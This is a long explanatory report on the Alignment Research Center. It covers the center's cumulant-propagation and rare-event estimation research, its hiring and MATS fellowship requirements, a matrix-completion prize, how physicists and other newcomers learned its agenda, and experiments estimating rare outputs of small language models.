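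Another experiment trained a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the error to be reduced. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the sampling errors in ordinary training vary from step to step and partly cancel out, whereas the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic. Another is that the small network stops being random as it learns, and the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks.

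### Why rare events need the third cumulant

To study rare events, the authors replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

The third cumulant matters much more for a tail probability than for an ordinary average. Suppose a value has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, so its distribution is slightly skewed. The average of ReLU hardly changes, because ReLU's third Hermite coefficient, c₃, is zero. The probability of exceeding 3 is 0.135% for a Gaussian, and the third-order term of the Hermite expansion adds 0.059 percentage points, a 44% increase.

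The experiment confirmed this. When Wu and colleagues used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the last value before the threshold, and assumed that the value was Gaussian, most of the error came from ignoring third- and higher-order cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from samples as well gave better results, and calculating it from the weights, as cumulant propagation does, gave the best. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative until the probabilities approached one in 57 million.

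At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero. The example above suggests why. With a threshold of 5 instead of 3, the third-order correction is twice as large as the Gaussian probability it is meant to correct, so later terms matter too. The algorithm is therefore still far from handling probabilities like 2⁻²⁵⁶.

### What earlier researchers had done

Others had worked out much of the second-order case. Earlier methods tracked means and variances but ignored the covariances between neurons, or approximated them for particular activation functions. Wright and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to measure how uncertain a network's answers are. They derived the exact series for any activation function with a well-defined average. Their method assumes that the values entering each activation function are Gaussian, which limits its accuracy however many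 terms of the series one uses. Wu and colleagues found that in wide random networks the later terms make very little difference unless one also tracks third-order cumulants.

Fischer and colleagues came even closer to ARC's algorithm, because their formulas cover cumulants of any order. They worked in neuroscience and physics departments in Germany and Canada. They organised the sums with Feynman diagrams, a standard tool in physics, and for ReLU they replaced the Taylor series with an expansion equivalent to the Hermite one. ARC's paper adds a full algorithm for arbitrarily high orders and a proof of how its error and running time depend on the width.

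Unlike ARC, Fischer and colleagues applied their method to trained networks. On a simple logic task and on recognising handwritten digits, means and covariances captured most of what the internal layers did, though the first layer also used higher-order patterns in the data. This result is encouraging but covers only typical behaviour on easy tasks. ARC expects certain higher-order cumulants to matter much more in trained networks than in random ones, and expects the algorithm to need advice about which to track.

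### Which steps each field would recognise

| Part of the work | Who would find it familiar | Where they would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over inputs with the weights fixed | Physicist | Materials with frozen impurities |
| Sums over connected diagrams | Physicist | Cluster expansions and Feynman diagrams |
| Treating each layer as nearly Gaussian | Probabilist | Central limit theorem, Edgeworth expansions |
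| Hermite expansion | Probabilist or physicist | Functions of Gaussian variables, quantum mechanics |
| Comparing running times at equal error | Complexity theorist | Analysis of algorithms |
| Limiting how fast the target error may shrink | Complexity theorist | Definitions in cryptography |
| Splitting tables of cumulants into parts that rotations don't mix | Pure mathematician | Representation theory |

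The six authors' training covered most of this table, but the paper doesn't list who contributed which step, and each author may not have worked on the part closest to their training. None of the six is known to have specialised in probability, the field the work draws on most, although statistical physics and Christiano's statistical learning theory both depend on it.

The order of events also makes it hard to credit any one field. Christiano, Neyman and Xu described cumulant propagation in 2022, before anyone known to be a physicist had co-authored an ARC paper, and Fischer and colleagues published their physics version the same year. Physicists could therefore have supplied most of the method, but ARC had the basic idea without them. The corrections for repeated neurons, which made the algorithm competitive, belong to probability, and ARC found them while trying to meet a standard from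 computer science.

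## How has ARC found and chosen its researchers?

ARC's hiring notices from 2022 to 2026 don't require a degree in any particular subject. Over those years, ARC changed which abilities it looked for and came to rely on trial visits to test for them.

### From alignment puzzles to theoretical training

*ARC is hiring!* advertised a hiring round in early 2022, months before the first paper on heuristic estimation. ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Xu, and wanted one or two more. It most wanted people who felt "excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples" in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), which is about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its ordinary answers don't. ARC explained on the EA Forum that it wanted methods that would work in every plausible situation. Its researchers could nearly always reject a proposal with pen and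 paper by thinking of a situation where it would fail.

Applicants didn't need any research background. ARC thought they might fit especially well if they had designed algorithms, proved theorems or formalised concepts. It thought the same of applicants who knew a lot of mathematics and computer science, since many of its counterexamples came from those fields. It also valued having thought hard about alignment, but didn't mention physics.

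*ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* announced the 2023 hiring round, after about a year of work on heuristic estimation. The research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so ARC now had "more of a need for people with a strong theoretical background", such as in mathematics, physics or computer science. ARC welcomed people with a relevant background "regardless of whether they have worked on AI alignment before".

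ARC did not require experience in alignment in either its 2022 or its 2023 hiring round. In 2022, having thought about alignment for a long time counted in an applicant's favour. In 2023, ARC stressed theoretical training, but it still considered people with no research record who were keen to work on alignment.

ARC suggested that applicants look at its recent problems to judge whether they could contribute. Some were purely mathematical, and others were questions that nobody had yet stated precisely. Many were in between, such as repairing the 2022 version of cumulant propagation.

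### A test, a call and a day on site

In 2022, candidates had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day at ARC, with a longer trial where possible. In 2023, ARC kept the day on site but replaced the interview with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles and a 30-minute non-technical phone call. Physics was among the backgrounds ARC wanted, but ARC's description of the test mentions no physics section.

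A prospective applicant asked whether the test was at the level of a mathematical olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. ARC replied that the questions varied but were generally easier, and that graduates with a relevant background should find them accessible. It cared more about research ability than about solving self-contained problems under time pressure, so it also looked at candidates' research records. It acknowledged that research ability is very hard to assess.

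ARC offered visiting positions of one to three months to test whether someone would suit a permanent job, and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. It was also willing to hire people permanently without a visit, but expected to do so only when their research record was easy to evaluate.

ARC published the expected rate, but its hiring notices don't give the actual one. Before the 2023 notice, the team had between zero and three temporary members at a time, so one or two decisions could have changed the rate considerably. The rate also excludes everyone ARC turned down before the visit. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of the year.

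### Visitors and fellows in 2025 and 2026

ARC's next job posting, *Researcher*, is undated but cites papers from 2025. ARC kept the three stages of selection, the length of visits, the expectation about half of visitors and the usual salary range of $150,000 to $400,000 a year, which it had also offered in 2022. The permanent team had grown from three people to five. ARC added machine learning to the fields where it was meeting concrete problems, and described practical experience of it as "a plus" but not a requirement.

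On its current hiring page, ARC offers visits year-round, typically for ten weeks. Most of the team joined this way, and direct hiring has "significantly higher requirements". ARC no longer says how many visitors it expects to keep. It says most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, so people without one can still apply but have poorer odds.

ARC also finds researchers through the MATS fellowship. It changed its requirements for fellows between two undated listings from 2026. The listing that still names Neyman as a mentor is probably the older one.

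| Requirement | MATS, older listing | MATS, newer listing |
|---|---|---|
| Background at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | Essential, in mathematics | Essential, in mathematics, physics or computer science |
| Productive research without a formal problem statement | Essential | Preferred |
| Good communication about technical topics | Not listed | Essential |
| Interest in ARC's wider agenda | Not listed | Essential |
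| Theoretical computer science or machine learning theory | Preferred | Optional |
| Basic machine learning engineering | Preferred | Optional |
| Possible interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027 | Essential | Essential |

ARC doesn't ask for a doctorate in either listing, although most of the people who wrote its papers had at least begun one. Fellows therefore need much less training than the typical author has. ARC also uses fellowships to recruit, since it asks fellows to be open to a full-time job.

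ARC's older listing required fellows to be able to work without a formal problem, because its researchers spend much of their time looking for the right formalisation or working towards a goal that isn't yet clear. ARC gave no reason for later making this ability optional. It may have done so because the matching sampling principle now gives researchers a clear target, to beat sampling on a given type of computation, so a fellow can start from a well-defined problem. ARC may also have wanted more applicants. The newer listing opens the fellowship to more people, because a physicist or computer scientist no longer has to match a mathematics major.

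### A prize for two matrix problems

ARC has also sought help from people it had no plans to hire. On 3 May 2023, Christiano posted *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, which offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems. Both grew out of the difficulty that replacing unknown covariances with zeros can give a negative variance.

In the first problem, only m entries of an n × n table are known, including the whole diagonal. The task is to decide, in time roughly proportional to nm, whether the missing entries can be filled in to make the table positive semidefinite. A symmetric table is positive semidefinite if, when it is read as a table of covariances, no weighted sum of the quantities has a negative variance.

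For example, suppose four quantities A, B, C and D each have variance 1, and the covariances of A with B, B with C, and C with D are all 0.9. Nobody has computed the covariance of A with C or of B with D. The three known values force the covariance of A and D to be at least 0.216. If someone reports that it is 0, no values for the two missing covariances can be consistent with the reported ones. Each reported value is possible on its own, and the conflict appears only when you follow the chain from A to D. In a large table, such chains can overlap in a vast number of ways.

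The time limit comes from how ARC's estimators would use the table. Each known entry is a sum of n products, so computing m of them takes about nm steps, and ARC wanted to fill the gaps in about the same time. For 10,000 quantities (n) and 100,000 known entries (m), that is a billion steps. Standard methods take about a trillion steps just to check a complete table of that size.

The second problem is to take a matrix A and m entries of the product AAᵀ and find, again in time nm, a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with those entries. The full product is one such matrix, but it takes too long to compute. For either problem, Christiano would also accept a proof, based on a hardness assumption from the literature, that no fast enough algorithm exists.

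In the comments on the prize, one reader suggested that the first problem was NP-hard, then withdrew the claim after a closer look at the proof it relied on. Another solved easy cases of the second problem, such as the case where the diagonal needn't match. Jacob Stavrianos and Som Bagchi gave a reason to doubt that the first problem had a solution as fast as Christiano wanted.

Christiano allowed a small error ε in deciding whether a table was positive semidefinite, but wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so that extra precision would add little time. Stavrianos and Bagchi considered filling every gap with zero. Checking the result means finding the smallest eigenvalue (a factor by which a matrix stretches certain vectors) of a table that is mostly zeros. The obvious methods that take advantage of the zeros take time that grows as a power of 1/ε. This suggested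 that the problem was hard but didn't prove it, since a solution might avoid that step. Christiano later wrote that he strongly suspected the logarithmic version of the first problem was unsolvable, and advised people not to start on it.

Nobody submitted a complete solution. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, it awarded three partial prizes of $500:

- Elad Hazan solved a related problem and pointed ARC to a relevant paper.
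- Bagchi and Stavrianos won for the analysis above.
- Shalev Ben-David showed how to reduce the task to computing a quantity called the gamma-2 norm.

ARC guessed that a running time polynomial in 1/ε was possible, though still challenging. In January 2024, Angell presented solutions with this kind of running time in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*.

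The contest also helped change what ARC required of an estimator. ARC had hoped that a single set of arguments would give a non-negative estimated variance for every weighted sum at once, but it now expected this to be too hard to compute. Neyman had proved a related limit, assuming P ≠ PP. (PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of a program's possible random choices lead to the answer "yes". It contains NP, so this assumption is even safer than P ≠ NP.) ARC therefore settled for a weaker requirement, under which an estimator needs to avoid a negative answer for a particular sum only after receiving a proof about that sum.

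It is less clear whether the prize brought in any researchers. ARC's *AlgZoo* post credits Stavrianos, so at least one prizewinner went on to contribute. But Stavrianos and Bagchi had discussed their objection with Christiano before posting it, and they may have known ARC before the contest. ARC warned applicants in 2023 that the two problems were unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed. Doing well on them would have been impressive, but most of the job involved messier questions.

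### Talks, dinners and a government fund

Some people come to ARC through personal contacts. The physicist who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had known of ARC since it began but had never followed its research closely. The physicist met Winer at a workshop, where they found that they had acquaintances in common. They had also spoken by phone years earlier, when the physicist was applying to PhD programmes. Winer soon came to Yale to give a talk about his work with ARC, and after dinner that evening he suggested that the physicist visit ARC.

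The physicist doesn't mention a test or an interview, but the visit lasted only two weeks, so this isn't evidence that ARC waives them for job candidates. The visit does show how a talk in a university department can reach somebody who isn't looking for work in AI safety. Physicists are likely to know many other physicists, so this kind of recruitment also tends to bring in people from the same fields as ARC's existing researchers. ARC hasn't said how many of its visitors first heard of it through a colleague.

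The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is trying to attract theorists on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues acknowledge funding for their paper from its Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The project launched in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

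In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) announced the institute's related conference and wrote that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory working on safety, including people who hadn't worked on it before. He posted the announcement on a discussion site for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Many of the site's readers are mathematicians.

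The institute divided its agenda by discipline so that researchers could go straight to the questions in their own field, as it explains in *Our priority research areas*. The mathematical fields include complexity theory, probability, learning theory and information theory. Irving's description of learning dynamics also includes work based on algebraic geometry.

Two of these fields contain ARC's problems almost unchanged. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* has a section on heuristic arguments that invites researchers to prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture, although ARC doubts that a proof is possible. It also asks for ways to estimate the probabilities of rare events, including algorithms far too slow to use if they are theoretically interesting. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* begins with the problem of estimating probabilities too small to measure by sampling,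 and recommends benchmarks by Gabriel Wu and Hilton.

A statistician or complexity theorist can therefore work on these questions without moving to Berkeley or passing ARC's test. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the fund, describes one such project, in which Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is developing statistical methods for measuring very rare failures in language models. UK AISI had expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute still plans other academic grants.

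### Why take the job?

ARC also has to persuade qualified people that its problems deserve their time. When it advertised the 2023 round on an online forum, one reader objected that the 2022 paper hadn't done this. The paper's main contribution was a set of open problems, but it discussed their possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in the last appendix. The reader, who admitted not having studied the whole paper closely, had expected the authors to work out what they would do with a heuristic estimator before they wrote about how to build one.

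The reader pointed out that countless random mathematical statements are open, so being open isn't enough to make a problem interesting. People also value famous problems because a solution may require a new insight or imply many other results, or because the statement itself may make a confused idea precise. Someone deciding whether to drop their current research for ARC's would have to trust a vision that ARC hadn't yet explained. The reader still saw clear advantages in the job and thought work of this general kind was important.

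Christiano called this a reasonable view. ARC had concentrated on finding estimators because he was fairly convinced they would be useful, and he saw designing them as the main technical risk. He agreed that ARC needed to explain the estimators' value in public now that it was hiring again, and he hoped to write something within weeks.

He also gave an example in which developers have a trustworthy test for catastrophic behaviour. An estimator could give the probability that a model fails the test on some type of input, even if nobody can produce such inputs in a laboratory. Developers could search for the type of input with the highest probability of failure, adjust the model to lower that probability, and repeat. This might reduce the failure rate to far below one divided by the number of training examples, which is roughly the rate at which ordinary training stops being informative.

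This example explains well what an estimator would be for. It is less effective at showing that the paper's particular problems are worth solving, because a mathematician could accept the example and still doubt that those problems lead to a working estimator. ARC's later results are easier to appreciate, because a probabilist can see why beating random sampling on a wide network is interesting without having any opinion about AI risk. By its 2025 posting, ARC could also refer applicants to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a general account of its work.

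In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano appeals directly to people who care about AI safety. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of success. To succeed by his definition, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data. It would then have to use the explanations to make accurate estimates, even for questions that sampling can't answer. It would have to do all this before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary.

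Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A one-in-ten chance of removing a fifth of the risk would have the same effect. He thinks few other jobs offer as much, and that if the approach is wrong, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. A mathematician who joins is therefore less likely to spend years on a hopeless idea. These figures are his own judgements, and he doesn't derive them from a model or past cases.

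He was recruiting for several roles, including a chief of staff and someone to lead ARC's use of AI in its own research, and planned another hiring round for researchers within months. In the discussion below the post, he also gave one of the main arguments against joining. He thinks it fairly likely that existing alignment methods could work in principle, and that an AI takeover would happen only because developers had applied them badly. In that case, a technically skilled person might do more good by improving the methods already in use.

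## How did newcomers learn what they lacked?

People who join ARC usually know one part of the mathematics well and have to pick up the rest. Only two of them, both physicists, have described in any detail how they did it.

### A short visit and a long detour

The physicist who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had followed AI safety research, especially mechanistic interpretability, until PhD work took over in about 2022. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a trained network into small, recognisable programs. The physicist knew little of ARC's research beyond the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, and had trouble seeing what experiments could follow from that research.

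Neyman's post on the matching sampling principle made the newer agenda easier to grasp, and the physicist explains it by analogy with bridges. Engineers judge a bridge's safety by working out from physical causes how often it should fail in heat, storms or heavy traffic, not by observing that bridges seldom collapse. The physicist also compares ARC's approach with probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. The analogy is good, and it extends to the method's main weakness, its reliance on independent failures.

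During the two weeks in Berkeley, ARC provided small projects suited to a statistical physicist. The physicist compares ARC to a university computer science lab, where researchers have their own projects and meet regularly to resolve whatever is blocking them. ARC also shares its building with 15 to 20 other safety organisations, and the physicist sat at different lunch tables to meet their staff. The account includes no finished result, so it shows only how quickly a physicist can start on ARC's problems.

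Winer, who invited the physicist, took much longer to join. In *AI Chased Me From Academia* (2026), he writes that he called a friend at ARC, who gave him "a giant reading list". He worked through the background material, then visited ARC for a week in 2023.

His project was to approximate the permanent of a Wishart matrix. A small example is a two-by-two matrix built from two rows of ten random numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squares of one row, and both of the other entries are the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two rows. The permanent is the product of the diagonal entries plus the product of the other two. The diagonal entries are independent and average 10 each, so their product averages 100. The other two entries average 0, so someone who presumed they were independent would estimate their product as 0.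 But they are the same number, so their product is a square, which averages 10. The permanent therefore averages 110 over all such matrices. Estimating the permanent of one particular large matrix is much harder.

Winer's reading had prepared him for this kind of mathematics, but he couldn't explain what it had to do with AI safety, and ARC's staff couldn't make it clear to him either. When Christiano explained it, Winer understood, but the feeling faded once Christiano left the room. Winer thinks nearly everyone's understanding of the plan was brittle at the time because ARC depended so heavily on one person's vision.

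Winer then took a physics job at the Institute for Advanced Study and asked Boris Hanin, a mathematician at Princeton who studies machine learning theory, to collaborate. In 2024 he spent more time on neural networks than on physics. He worked on scaling laws and training dynamics with Hanin's group, and answered questions in ARC's online chat when his expertise seemed useful.

Hanin's current Princeton seminar, *Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), gives some idea of what the field covers. It is for PhD students from mathematics, physics, statistics and similar fields. It starts with what a neural network is, and within three weeks reaches the behaviour of training algorithms in very high dimensions.

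Winer has mixed feelings about that year. His papers from it were not well received in academia, and he considers them useless for alignment. He did learn the basics of a field that matters to ARC, where he says nobody had formal training in it. But he thinks he would have gained different skills if he had joined ARC at the start of 2024, so his story is not evidence that newcomers need a year of machine learning theory first.

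Even this training fit imperfectly. Deep learning theorists commonly study annealed averages, as in work co-written by Hanin that Wu and colleagues cite, while ARC's algorithm estimates quenched ones. A theorist who moves to ARC can keep many of the same tools but has to apply them to a different question.

Winer visited ARC again in April 2025 and returned for ten weeks that summer, still doubtful about the plan. Early on, he listed everything ARC would have to accomplish and guessed the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gave 8.5%, which he asks readers to treat as only an order-of-magnitude estimate. His colleagues' own estimates were not much higher. He also looked for counterexamples to the matching sampling principle, which the team wrote down that summer, and Lecomte refuted them all.

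ARC offered him a full-time job near the end of his visit. He tried to split his time between physics and ARC for a semester, then decided in December to join ARC. In June 2026, about three years after he had failed to explain his own project, he wrote ARC's public overview of its research.

It is hard to know how much of this change came from better teaching, more study or a clearer subject. Winer says that by the end of the summer of 2025, several people, including him, could explain the agenda to outsiders. They had all just spent months turning it into a more precise conjecture. Newcomers in 2023 had to learn something that ARC's researchers were still struggling to put into words.

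### Internships and earlier jobs

Neyman had less to learn, because his thesis and ARC's work were both about reasoning with limited information and computing time. Shortly before he started full-time, he wrote in a forum comment that he had interned at ARC for four to five months. He said he was lucky to have found work that interested him so much and made good use of his skills.

Neyman's interests were already broader than his degree suggests. He lists a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Number Theory*, along with work on auctions and on combining expert opinions. His experience with number theory may have helped with the 2022 paper, which uses many examples from that field, although he doesn't say so.

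Neyman also weakly suspected that Berkeley's effective altruism community (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) made it harder for him to have original thoughts after he moved there. So much was going on that he spent little time alone with his ideas, and there may have been more of a "party line". The visiting physicist enjoyed the same crowded environment, but stayed only two weeks.

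Hilton had already learned machine learning at OpenAI. The biographies of Lecomte and Robinson don't cover how they filled the gaps in their training, and it is also unclear how Matolcsi learned the agenda well enough to write his posts on its obstacles.

### Mentors, colleagues and a curriculum

MATS fellows at ARC get more structured help. MATS says each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and that two or three hours is not uncommon. A typical fellow also spends about a quarter of the time, or about ten hours in a forty-hour week, working with other researchers or learning about their research. That is several times as long as the mentor meetings, so most of the teaching may come from colleagues.

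ARC pairs each fellow with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests, and the two choose a project together. Most fellows work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. A computer scientist could start with a familiar problem and then move to one that needs more probability. ARC also encourages fellows to work with outside researchers who have expertise that ARC lacks.

The projects allow different starting points. In its older listing, MATS divides them into theoretical, philosophical and empirical projects. A theoretical project might involve estimating permanents, an empirical one testing an algorithm, and a philosophical one working out how to use heuristic arguments to recognise when a network produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reason.

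Papers with authors from several fields probably also help newcomers learn what they lack. The paper on random MLPs has four joint first authors, including a computer scientist, a number theorist and a physicist, and none of them would have known everything in it at the start. Its main text introduces cumulants and Hermite expansions from their definitions, and an appendix gives pseudocode for the two simplest versions of the algorithm. A newcomer can implement those before attempting the general version, which needs a long technical supplement to describe in full.

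In July 2022, Hilton published a deep learning curriculum of papers and exercises that emphasizes topics relevant to aligning language models. Hilton meant it for people who already knew the basics, and expected most of them to find it hard, especially without a mentor.

*deep_learning_curriculum_solutions*, by hollymandel, shows what the exercises involve. The learner built a transformer, taught it to reverse sequences, and trained it on the complete works of Shakespeare. For the unit on scaling, the learner trained image classifiers of different sizes on handwritten digits and reproduced a known relationship between size and performance. In other exercises, the learner split training across several processors and taught programs to balance a pole and land a simulated spacecraft.

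These exercises would teach a set theorist or physicist how people build and train networks. They have little to do with cumulants, permanents or hardness proofs, and the curriculum came out four months before ARC's first paper on heuristic estimation. It fills the practical part of the gap in machine learning that Winer noticed. None of ARC's researchers is known to have used it to prepare for the job.

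### What ARC gave its visitors to study

ARC's *AlgZoo* post, which covers work by researchers, visitors and collaborators, describes problems that look well suited to beginners. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, so a person can print every weight of the smallest ones.

One of them has ten parameters. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to say which is the second-largest, which for two numbers means the smaller. ARC built a version by hand that is always right, and its steps are easy to follow:

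1. Two neurons read the first number, x₀. One stores x₀ if it is positive, and the other stores −x₀ if x₀ is negative. The neuron without a value to store holds 0.
2. When the second number, x₁, comes in, the first neuron computes x₁ − x₀ and the second computes x₀ − x₁. Each replaces a negative result with 0.
3. The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the opposite. The network picks the position with the higher score.

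Given 3 and then 5, the neurons first hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network works in nearly the same way, but it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained why from the weights alone. Like a folded sheet of paper, the difference between the two scores is made up of six flat pieces, each covering a wedge of the possible inputs. The network is always right on four of them. On the other two, it should weigh both numbers equally, but its weights differ by about one part in 2,048, so it gets a thin sliver of inputs wrong. The size of that sliver gives the error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same accuracy.

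ARC also uses a method it calls surprise accounting to measure how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that could easily have gone either way counts as one bit. Here, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, and the pieces where the network is always right account for 4. The two near-equalities add about 22, because a match to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, which brings the total to about 40. If training needed about 40 bits of selection to find this network, nothing is left to explain. ARC finds this plausible and is fairly comfortable calling the explanation a full understanding.

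Checking every piece this way won't work for deep networks, where the number of pieces grows exponentially. With a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to shorten the work. ARC roughly matched sampling there and thinks it more or less understands the network.

The researchers looked for neurons with recognisable functions in the 432-parameter network, which Chen trained and first analysed. Two of the neurons together track the largest number so far. When a new number arrives, the first neuron takes the sum of the two old values, and the second takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. Given 2, 5 and 3 in turn, the pair holds 0 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 5 and 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative.

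Two more neurons compute similar quantities, each leaving out one of the earlier numbers, and a third computes how far the largest number so far exceeds the latest one. Leaving a number out is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons, while the trained one has 16, 11 of which remain mostly unexplained.

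Someone with school algebra can follow the ten-parameter case, and the argument about the running maximum needs only a short proof by induction. For most of the larger networks in the collection, including the one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough. The collection is therefore a good place to learn what ARC means by an explanation, but a network with only a few hundred more parameters than an exercise can be an unsolved research problem.

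### Learning through experiments

Gabriel Wu, the former intern, entered the field through experiments on small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out to estimate the probability that a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a particular, very unlikely one.

They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. Some inputs were strings of hexadecimal characters, while others were fragments of Python code, random Spanish, or capital letters after the words "She screamed". To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

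Each estimation method could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs. Even the most likely targets would appear less than once, on average, in that many random inputs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always return zero. The "true" values for the rarest targets are also rough, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

The researchers compared four methods:

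| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) | Picks input tokens that tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) | Changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines them |
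| Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score |

ITGIS and MHIS are both forms of importance sampling, which makes a rare event common in the sample and then corrects for this. Suppose a model outputs the target exactly when the last word is "zebra", which happens once in a million inputs. A sampler could put "zebra" last half the time and count each success as two millionths of a success. Half the runs succeed, so the average is the correct one in a million. MHIS can also handle combinations of words. If the model outputs the target only when the last two words match, ITGIS may miss this because it chooses each word separately.

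QLD applies the presumption of independence. Suppose four runs give the pairs (4, 2), (0, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 0), and the model outputs the target when the two numbers add up to more than 7. None of the four runs does this. But the first and second numbers are uncorrelated, so QLD treats them as independent and combines each first number with each second number. One of the 16 combinations, 4 with 4, adds up to more than 7, so the estimate is 1/16. With 65,536 runs there are more than four billion combinations, but an algorithm can quickly count the ones that pass the threshold by sorting the numbers. The estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If the two numbers could never both be 4, the true probability in this example would be zero.

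Wu and Hilton gave each estimate a penalty of r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Penalizing underestimates of a rare event more heavily is sensible if the event is dangerous. Because the penalty is undefined for an estimate of zero, the researchers first adjusted each method's raw estimates with a fitted curve.

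Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD. GLD hardly improved on guessing the same well-chosen number for every target. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The researchers had finalised the methods on four of the eight kinds of input, and the results on the other four were qualitatively the same.

This result was disappointing for heuristic estimation because the methods that search for examples beat the one based on the presumption of independence. Wu and Hilton remained interested in QLD because importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that trigger the event. It would fail on a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input, because finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible. Yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output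 as random. Wu and Hilton also point out that using importance sampling to lower a model's failure rate amounts to adversarial training, the existing practice of finding bad inputs and training on them; a method like QLD might offer something new.

The experiments used inputs with independent tokens, and developers could simply block a single dangerous token. But the general approach allows more interesting events. For example, "writes buggy code" could be defined as "GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs", which is exact but slow to check.

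The project suited a newcomer partly because every method would get a score. It required programming and some probability, but no new definition of a heuristic argument. Senior colleagues supplied theory. Christiano advised, and Matolcsi and Robinson made "intermediate theoretical contributions", in the paper's words. The code is public, and others have since built on the work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses QLD as a baseline for methods that sample rare events among a trained transformer's internal activations.

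### The gaps by starting field

Winer does not reproduce the reading list his friend gave him, so the table below is an inference from what ARC's papers assume. The exercises are illustrations and are not part of ARC's training. Backgrounds vary, and many computer scientists will know more probability than the table suggests.

| Starting field | Already familiar | To learn first | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
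| Computer science | Algorithms, hardness, advice | Cumulants and Hermite expansions | Find the third-order cumulant of two random bits and their XOR |
| Pure mathematics | Proofs, definitions, counterexamples | Gaussian probability and the cost of computation | Compare an algorithm with sampling for equal running time |
| Physics | Gaussian averages, diagrams, frozen randomness | Worst-case reasoning and precise claims about algorithms | Break the gate-by-gate estimate with one gate |
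| Machine learning | Training networks, experiments, sampling | Proofs, cumulants and estimates that don't generalise from samples | Estimate how often a number has an even number of prime factors |

In the computer scientist's exercise, writing the bits as +1 and −1 turns the XOR into a product, up to a sign. Let X and Y be independent bits with mean zero, and let Z = XY. Then Z also has mean zero, and any two of the three variables are independent, so every covariance between them is zero. But XYZ is always 1. The formula for the average of a product of three variables has five terms. Four of them contain a mean and vanish, so the fifth, the third-order cumulant, must be 1. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would guess 0 for the average of XYZ.

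The pure mathematician can track cumulants up to the second order in a network of width 256. Multiplying the covariances by a weight matrix takes about 256³ steps, while one run of the network takes about 256² steps per layer. A sampler could therefore do about 256 runs in the same time, and its mean squared error would be about 1/256 of the output's variance. Wu and colleagues' theory gives an error of order 1/256² for their algorithm. These figures ignore constant factors and the effect of depth, both of which matter in practice, but they show why a formula must be correct and also take less computation than sampling for the same accuracy.

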